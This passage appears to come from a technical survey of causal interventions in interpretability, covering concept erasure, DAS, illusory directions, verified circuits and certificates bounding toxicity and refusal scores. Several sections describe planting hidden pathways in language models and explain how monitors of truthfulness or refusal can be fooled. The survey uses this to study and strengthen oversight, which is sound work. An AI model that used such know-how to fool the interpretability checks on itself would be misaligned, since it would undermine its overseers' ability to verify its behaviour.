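In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed a property instead of removing it. They studied sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". To choose "is" over "are", BERT has to treat the verb as outside the clause "the officers love". Their method, AlterRep, used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside such a clause from words outside it, then set the sign of the activation's component along each direction to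 mark a word as inside or outside.

Probes could read the property in every layer of BERT, but changing it had the expected effect only in the middle layers. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it started at only 8%, which left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong verb, the probability fell by as much as 16 points. Changes along random directions produced no such pattern. The researchers advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones, because a linear method can miss information that the network uses nonlinearly.

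### How completely the edits worked

If the model behaves normally after an erasure, either it didn't need the concept or the erasure failed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, separate these explanations by checking the edited activations with *validation probes*, trained on different data from the probes that guided the edit. *Completeness* measures how far the edit achieved its goal for the targeted property. If a validation probe gives "plural" a probability p after an attempt to remove grammatical number, the completeness is

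1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when it is certain. If the edit is meant to change singular to plural, the completeness is simply p. *Selectivity* measures how little the edit changed the probes' readings of other properties.

They tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number, and selectivity was measured on the other noun's number. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its best setting. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the other two measures, so it is low if either of them is.

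| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | change to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | change to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

(RLACE finds what to delete through a contest with a linear classifier. FGSM shifts the activation in whichever direction most quickly changes the answer of a small neural network.)

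A completeness of 0.33 means that, after INLP, the validation probes still gave one of the two answers a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP and succeeded completely. Canby and colleagues suggest that the results differ because AlterRep tries to switch the subject's number, while INLP tries to remove it. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the validation probes never saw an activation like the ones that removal aims for. The low figures may therefore partly reflect how probes respond to unfamiliar activations. Either way, a removal that leaves behaviour unchanged is weak evidence that the concept is unnecessary. The comparison covers one model and one grammatical task and does not include LEACE.

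For a verified bound, setting the score is also better than removing it because removal methods often replace the score with its average, which may be above the limit. The four comments average 3.1 along (0.6, 0.8), above the limit of 2.8 proved earlier. If the model still refuses with every score at 3.1, we learn nothing about inputs that satisfy the bound. Setting every score to 0.6, the average for harmless comments, would test whether the model still refuses when the bound is satisfied.

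Simai and colleagues' decoder can make this kind of change nonlinearly. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, they decoded each activation twice, once as toxic and once as non-toxic, and added the difference to the original. The average toxicity of the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and to 0.018 when they tripled the edit. The text also strayed further from the prompt, so toxicity may have fallen at the higher strength partly because the edit removed other content too.

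### Damage that makes a direction look necessary

An edit that destroys other information can stop a behaviour that never depended on the concept. This effect can be large, as Elazar and colleagues' results for grammatical relations show. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-entry activation, and accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so very little of the drop can be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. When the experimenters hid the word that BERT had to predict, both removals reduced accuracy to 4.67%.

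Random removal is a useful control but an imperfect one. A direction that INLP selects may carry much more of the activation's variation than a random direction does, in which case the control understates the damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained the prediction step. With parts of speech restored, accuracy recovered fully, but with grammatical relations it reached only 74%. The removal had evidently taken more than the labels. (Giving BERT the labels and retraining raised accuracy by three or four points even with nothing removed, so a full recovery is slightly less impressive than it looks.)

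A more precise edit can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment in each layer of BERT, with 18 types. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the types partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. The two methods would therefore have led someone to certify different layers.

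### Backups that make a direction look unnecessary

The opposite error is to dismiss a direction because something else takes over when it is deleted. In the toy network that computes y = max(h1, h2), suppose a comment has both entries at 0.8. Deleting either one leaves the refusal in place, but deleting both stops it. An experimenter who deletes them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

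Backups can also compensate for the deletion. Suppose a direction adds 10 to the logit for refusing, and a backup adds 7 once the direction is gone, matching the 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The experimenter sees a drop of only 3. Holding the later components at their values from the original run would show the full drop of 10.

The relevant figure depends on the claim. The 10 measures how much the model normally relies on the direction. But the backup can still act when a real input has a low score, so the 3 is closer to what an upper bound on behaviour would achieve. Calling the direction unnecessary is therefore wrong as a description of how the model normally works, though it is a correct warning about the certificate. That warning is less certain if the deletion pushed the activation outside its natural range, because the backup may respond differently to a naturally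 low score.

One way to deal with backups is to erase the concept at every layer. *Concept scrubbing*, also from the LEACE paper, applies LEACE at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, fits a new edit there, and continues to the last layer. Fitting the edits in sequence matters because each one changes what the later layers compute. The paper used this method to remove part-of-speech information from several language models and measured their prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where higher is worse.

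| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The researchers take these results as strong evidence that the models rely on parts of speech. They also tried SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between entries. It raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE, so using SAL alone would have greatly overstated the effect. Even with LEACE, the scrubbed Pythia-12B predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies would. A model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to use those frequencies, so the edits probably damaged other information too. Erasing at every layer reduces the risk that a backup hides the concept's importance, but it also lets damage accumulate across layers.

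## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

Swapping a score can make a model produce the predicted output in a way that it never does on ordinary inputs. An experimenter who takes this success at face value may conclude that the wrong direction tracks the concept. Checking for a predicted output seems to avoid two problems with erasure, where damage can make a direction look necessary and backups can make it look unnecessary, but it doesn't show how the model produced the output.

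### An inert direction joined to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a very small example. Their network receives a number x, computes the activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h2 + h3.

The output always equals x, and x reaches the output through h3. The entry h1 also equals x, but it is inert because the output doesn't depend on it. The entry h2 is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but setting it to another value would change the output.

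The table shows four ways of patching from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Replacing h1 or h2 alone has no effect, but a swap along v, which combines them, works as well as replacing h3. The source and base scores along v differ by 4/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. This adds half of the difference in h1 between the two inputs to h2, where the weight of 2 restores the full amount. The swap works for every pair of inputs, so v has an IIA of 100%, even though neither h1 nor h2 normally carries x to the output.

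Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. After a clause about Mary and John going shopping, the model completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads (components that move information between words) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. Layer 8 also has a block of 3,072 neurons that contributes little to the task. The block's activation passes through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the block's output.

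The experimenters used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in this block, and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

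| What the patch replaces | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "inert" means only that the three main heads that choose the name don't read it.)

In the neuron block, removing the inert part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the block's direction works like v. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist regardless of what the block has learned.

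Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that a good direction can fail the test of removing its inert part. In the small network, the right direction is (0, 0, 1). The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so removing the inert part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the intended change.

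This figure depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did with such vectors, removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. Patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5. But v without its inert part also points along (0, 2, 1), so it passes the rescaled test too. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, more than the right direction keeps. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs instead of one.

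Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the neuron block changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components share the task, and three with an effect of this size would change the answer. The logit difference averages about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. The patch reduces it by 46.7%, which lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, so the effect is real. But an experimenter who required a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would have rejected this direction.

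The deeper disagreement is about whether v is wrong at all. Rotating the small network's coordinates gives an equally accurate description in which v carries x, and Wu and colleagues regard such cases as facts about distributed representations, not illusions. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. But they reply that in a real model, the rotation would have to mix the neuron block with information that bypasses it, although the two have different functions.

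Whether a certificate holds depends more on the region of activations it covers than on whether the direction is called an "illusion". For real inputs, the score along v is x/√2, so an upper bound on the score limits the output. The bound doesn't limit the output in a box of activations where the entries vary separately, because the box can include activations such as (0, 0, 5), which has a score of 0 along v and an output of 5.

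### Activations that no input produces

No real input can produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1), because real inputs always make h1 and h3 equal. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will produce impossible activations for almost any natural shape that the set of real activations might have. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 5 around the origin. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same swap on a disc of radius r gives a point r√2 from the centre.

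A box whose sides are aligned with the swapped coordinates is the only shape in which swapping those coordinates between any two points always produces points that are still inside the shape. A proof that holds throughout such a box therefore covers every activation that an experimenter can create by swapping those coordinates between points in it.

Grant and colleagues found that DAS, patching along a difference of averages, and sparse autoencoders produced unnatural activations in language models. An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing afterwards. It can also be harmless when later layers depend only on the sign of a score, since an unusually large positive value then has the same effect as an ordinary one.

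In their example of a harmful case, a network chooses between classes A and B. Three units read a four-entry activation:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs A if any unit is above 0, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. An experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations to change the output to A.

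| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first does so through u3, which is 0 for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call such a route a *hidden pathway*. The second edited activation is also unnatural, but it produces A through u1, as natural inputs do.

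One safeguard they suggest is to move an edited activation to the nearest point between natural activations. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both edits, and all three units are 0 there. The safeguard therefore removes the success through u1 as well as the one through u3.

An edit that looks harmless in one context may also change the output in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number representing the context. The first edited activation still gives A when this number is 0.5 but gives C when it is 0.9, although no natural activation gives C while the number is below 1. Finding all such cases would require testing every context.

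### Planting the wrong mechanism on purpose

Grant and colleagues had no general method for separating harmful cases from harmless ones. Such a method is hard to test because nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

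Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is 0 on all the test prompts, so the models' answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x further along u than any prompt does switches the unit on, which then pushes the output. If an intervention gives the predicted answer, but not when the experimenters disable the planted units, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions.

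Liu and Chen first tried to detect these cases by measuring how far the patched activation was from natural ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Successes through planted units usually had patched activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted unit lets a small change in the activation change the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger one. On the agreement task, neither measure had an AUC above 0.62.

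Their own detector looks at the layers after the intervention. It repeats the run while forcing each later neuron to stay within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures

HPC = (logit difference lost) / (typical natural logit difference).

HPC stands for *hidden-pathway contribution*. Suppose natural prompts typically have a logit difference of 4, and a patch gives a difference of 3 in favour of "she". If keeping the neurons in their natural ranges changes the patched difference to −1, a loss of 4, then HPC is 1. The detector had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range.

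The detector can fail when only the combination of neurons is unusual. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1, but no natural input raises both above 0.5. The pair (0.9, 0.9) is unnatural even though each value is in range. Liu and Chen planted pathways that depend on such combinations across 128 neurons, and the detector's AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the neurons to a nearby natural combination before measuring the loss raised the AUC to 0.73 or more in most of these cases, but only to 0.48 for Qwen on pronouns.

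DAS was very good at finding planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted units were of the kinds that push neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their logit difference from those units. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted units powerful, so these figures show what DAS does when a strong shortcut exists and don't measure how often models contain one.

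To look for natural shortcuts, they applied the detector to unmodified models and counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary interventions on GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspicious. They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction DAS normally finds or the direction along which activations vary most. It succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, never suspiciously.

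In Qwen, the same restricted search succeeded 154 times on agreement, and 49 of those successes (about 32%) were suspicious. On pronouns, 10 of 71 successes were suspicious. Liu and Chen call these suspicious cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism, and because later layers may react to the forced ranges in ways that exaggerate the loss.

The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia rule out only shortcuts that push individual neurons outside their normal ranges. On models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left those ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

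An intervention that succeeds through a hidden pathway gives little support to either a lower or an upper bound. Suppose that raising a toxicity score to 5 makes a model refuse, but only by switching on a unit that no real comment activates. A real comment with a score of 5 may not lead to a refusal, so the experiment doesn't support a lower bound. It doesn't support an upper bound either, because the process that normally leads the model to refuse may not involve this score.

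### Edits that work in too many places

A successful edit may not show that its location is special, because edits elsewhere might work just as well. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started with an earlier method for making the model more truthful. It trains a probe on each head, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds the difference between the average activations for true and false answers at those heads. On questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, the method worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones.

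That comparison favours the selected heads, because the probes and the edits use the same activations. At a head where the probe does badly, the difference of averages is also likely to be mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, with the goal of making true answers more probable relative to false ones. At the selected heads, these edits made the answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all the heads did, but they were often just as effective at random heads.

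Sixteen heads might give the training a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of those had an accurate probe.

These edits are somewhat less local than they sound, because each one adds a fixed vector through the chosen head at a strength that depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The effect of editing one head can therefore depend on information about the answer from other heads. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, and Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

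If the share of effective heads were the same throughout the model, about 200 heads would each be enough to steer truthfulness. An upper bound on one head's score would therefore not reliably constrain truthfulness. If many heads normally influence it, the others can still do so while the bound holds, and if only a few do, a successful edit doesn't show which ones. Wang and Veitch write that monitoring truthfulness through a few heads would require showing that the location is unique, or at least necessary.

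*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already raised this problem in research on stored facts, warning that a successful edit at a location doesn't show that editing there was necessary or was the best option. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes a fact such as where the Eiffel Tower is by adjusting one layer's weights. Researchers had found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were close to an intervention along a single direction, and that intervention stopped working without the direction's inert part. Such an edit could create a new pathway to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

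### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS swaps components along straight directions. A more general method recodes the activation with an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*, swaps part of the code, and converts the result back into an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, as tested by swaps between actual runs. The theorem has five assumptions:

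- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Suppose φ gives input A the code (1, 1) and input B the code (2, 2), where the first number stands for the variable to swap. Swapping A's variable into B gives (1, 2). No input has this code, so φ can convert it into any activation, including one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Since every input has its own activation, φ can do this for every pair, and the predictions then all come true only because φ contains the answers.

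Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps. A small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% on the task of judging whether two pairs of items are alike. They also tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the sentences about Mary and John. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the map itself had evidently learned to do it.

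Maps trained on one set of names failed on another. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that it will work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues argue that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis.

Another response is to allow only linear maps. One reason, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, is that later parts of a system can probably read linear information easily. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

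A verifier that bounds w·h is already working with a linear score, so the theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't apply to it directly. But linear maps can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female and affects nothing. Suppose the activation is (g, n), where g is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", n is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the model writes "are" when n is above 0. "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). Swapping the woman's score along (1, 1)/√2 into the man's sentence gives

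(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1),

and the model writes "are", as if gender controlled the verb. The swap reads gender from one entry and writes number into the other. Unlike the dormant entry in the earlier network, the entry for number is active on ordinary inputs. In real language models, Sutter and colleagues found such combinations for verb agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

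Swaps that should change nothing show that the rule in this example is false. If both sentences are about a woman, the swap leaves the activation the same and the model writes "is", but the rule predicts "are". This check is weaker for toxicity and refusal, because models usually do refuse toxic requests. DAS could read toxicity from a copy that the model ignores, write it into a direction that causes refusal, and still pass the check.

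*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement on every swap doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A certificate has to specify one direction at one layer.

### Controls for a successful swap

The experimenter can first check whether replacing the whole activation has the same effect as changing it only along the direction. In GPT-2's neuron block, changing the activation along one direction changed the output, but replacing the whole activation had no effect. This mismatch is a warning sign, but it calls for further tests because cancelling effects elsewhere in the activation could also explain it.

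Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal is less able to bypass the patch. To check their residual-stream direction without relying on swaps, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names. The cosine between this calculated direction and the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Wu and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, also accept the residual stream as a place to search. Their own search reached an IIA of 70% there and 4% in the neuron block.

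The same search should also fail when there is no relevant direction to find. Experimenters can repeat it on a network with random weights, at random locations, or for a rule that the model doesn't follow, such as refusing comments that mention a colour. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% for toxicity is weak evidence if the colour rule reaches 85%. This comparison serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes.

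Testing on new names and wordings detects maps that have memorised their training examples, but it doesn't detect every dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues had tested the direction in the neuron block on new names, places and sentence patterns, and it still relied on a dormant pathway.

Training can also discourage unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model, a small penalty made patched activations more natural without lowering IIA, though it doesn't specifically target the harmful cases. Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But this penalty helps only if the search includes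 the directions that the model really uses. When they kept DAS away from those directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted units.

An upper bound on behaviour needs one more test, based on Wang and Veitch's experiment. The experimenter can learn edits at other locations that produce the behaviour, such as refusal, and record the certified score for each edit. If the model refuses while the score stays below the limit, then reaching the limit isn't necessary for refusal across all the activations that edits can create. Only a real input that produces refusal with a score below the limit would contradict a certificate about inputs.

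## Extending intervention results to every input, and judging a certificate

A verified bound covers every input in a region, but an experiment testing whether a network uses a score covers only the swaps that were run. A verifier can sometimes prove the result of an intervention for the whole region, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan did for small image networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

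### Circuits proved faithful over a region

A *circuit* is a set of a network's components, such as neurons, that researchers believe produces a behaviour. To test it, they keep the circuit running and patch all the other components. The circuit is *faithful* if its output stays close to the full network's. Write f(x) for the full network's output on x, and f_C(x | α) for the output when the circuit C runs on x and the other components take the values α. Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees over a region Z, with a tolerance δ:

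- **Input robustness.** For a fixed α, |f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z.
- **Patching robustness.** For a chosen input x, |f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some input in Z produces.

Suppose a toy network computes y = min(h1, h2), where h1 is how rude a comment's wording is and h2 is how hostile its meaning is. Let Z contain the comments with h1 between 0 and 0.3 and h2 between 0.6 and 0.9, and let the circuit keep only h1. If we patch h2 to 0.8, the output is h1, as in the full network, so the circuit is input-robust with δ = 0. It is also patching-robust, because any value of h2 between 0.6 and 0.9 gives the same output. Setting h2 to 0, which is common in practice, would make the output 0 and the error as large as 0.3.

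Testing a few inputs can miss failures on nearby inputs. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, t − 0.5), and t is 0.49 in the test image. Removing the neuron has no effect on the network's output for that image, but it does have an effect once a small change to the image raises t above 0.5.

Both guarantees compare two networks, but verifiers normally check one, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network, called a *siamese encoding*. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x and the full network receives z. Extra connections copy the activations of the non-circuit components from the full network into the circuit's half. The verifier covers every z in Z while x stays fixed.

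The verifier is α,β-CROWN, which computes a range for the difference and splits the problem into cases when that range is too wide to settle the question. To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier proves that what remains is still robust. They compare this with a method that checks only the sampled images, usually three per circuit. The table gives the results for input robustness.

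| Task | Components in the network | Sampling-based circuits that are robust | Average size (sampling / proof) | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images for taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

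All the circuits found with proof were robust, as the search guarantees. Sampling took less than half a second on average. For patching robustness, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with ordinary patching passed, and finding circuits with proof took 3 to 90 minutes. These percentages exclude circuits whose check timed out. In the patching test, that happened to 31% of the circuits for everyday objects.

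The percentages also depend on what counts as faithful. For digits, the standard test allowed the circuit's logit for the correct class to differ from the network's by up to 2, which doesn't guarantee that the two predict the same class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampling-based circuits for digits were robust.

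The regions are small: in the main test on digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. At 0.05, none of the sampling-based circuits were robust, and the circuits found with proof kept almost 29 of the 34 neurons, which made them hardly simpler than the full network. The patched values also came only from slightly altered copies of the same image. Swapping a toxicity score between a toxic comment and a harmless one is a much larger change than these proofs cover.

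### What a faithful circuit says about a direction

Hadad and colleagues' components are neurons and filters, but the definition of input robustness could also apply to a direction. Let the circuit keep the score along w and patch everything perpendicular to it in that layer. If no connection bypasses the layer, the circuit's output depends only on the score, so we can write it as g(score). Suppose a verifier proves three things:

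1. |g(score(z)) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.
2. score(z) ≤ c for every z in Z.
3. g is at most m at every score up to c.

Then f(z) ≤ m + δ for every z in Z. This bounds the behaviour, and the linking premise is also proved. In the example above, g(h1) = min(h1, 0.8) and δ = 0, so the bound h1 ≤ 0.3 gives y ≤ 0.3.

Faithfulness alone doesn't show that the network uses the score. In the network that computes max(h1, h2), the output over the same region is always h2. If we patch h2 to 0.75, the circuit that keeps only h1 always outputs 0.75, which is within 0.15 of the right answer even though h1 has no effect. A circuit with no components would do equally well. Hadad and colleagues' search once returned such an empty circuit, because it passed the test they had set.

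Checking that the circuit can't lose a component rules out such cases, but doesn't show that the network needs that component. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, x1 and x2, and six components combined by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component equals x2, two equal x1, two equal x1 XOR x2, and the last is always 0. The network's output is x2. The component that equals x2 reproduces this output alone, and so does any pair of one x1 component and one x1 XOR x2 component. Neither circuit can lose a component, and the two share no components.

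A verifier can show that the network uses a direction somewhere in Z by finding one input where removing the direction changes the output by more than δ. But an upper bound on behaviour requires a guarantee for every input in Z, such as the three-part argument above.

None of these proofs identifies the concept that the direction tracks. For a photograph of a bird, the circuit found with proof kept a filter that the sampling-based circuit had dropped. After looking at the filter's activations, Hadad and colleagues suggested that it might stabilise the signal in the lower part of the picture, where most of the perturbation was. The proof would still hold if this interpretation were wrong.

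*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees instead that a discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset that defines the concept. This protects against results that depend on a few unusual examples, but it doesn't separate two concepts that always appear together in that dataset.

A certificate can also fail because all the candidate hypotheses share an error. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a procedure that chooses between candidate causal models by testing interventions on which they disagree. The procedure used changes to the input image to certify that a network reads a pointer by its colour. Every candidate also predicted that flipping the pointer's bit inside the network would redirect the output, but flipping it had no effect. The procedure never tested this intervention because the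 candidates agreed about it.

### Confidence limits when a proof is too expensive

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. For those, the alternative is to sample interventions and put a confidence limit on the average result. Asiaee's intervals can remain valid even when experimenters check the results as they go and stop once they are satisfied. This flexibility widens the intervals. With 1,000 swaps, the simplest version has a margin of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 when the experimenter fixes the number of swaps in advance. Versions that adapt to the variance of the results reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

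Experimenters can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. If they choose a type of swap twice as often as planned, they give each result of that type half the weight, which keeps the estimated average correct. For an upper bound on behaviour, searching for failures may be more useful than estimating the average, because a single real input in R that shows the behaviour refutes the bound.

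Li and colleagues suggest also using the failures to divide the inputs into those where an interpretation works and those where it doesn't. Someone preparing a certificate could then choose R from the inputs where it works, although the division is still based on sampled pairs.

### Judging the toxicity boxes

Kezins and colleagues wanted to certify that their classifiers flag harmful text. Their concept is toxicity as a property of the text, which in practice they define by the 10,000 texts used to build the boxes. The certificate doesn't cover harms missing from those texts, such as privacy violations or help with self-harm.

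The inequality is a lower bound that requires the score to stay above the classifier's threshold everywhere in the box. To conclude that the classifier flags toxic texts, we also need the premise that the activation of every toxic text lies inside a box. This premise is far from true for Llama, whose single box left out more than three quarters of the new harmful texts. Concluding that a text is toxic because its score is high would instead require a premise that rules out false alarms.

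The proof also failed in every configuration. Even a successful proof would have covered only the last layer, and would not have shown which activations the rest of the model can produce.

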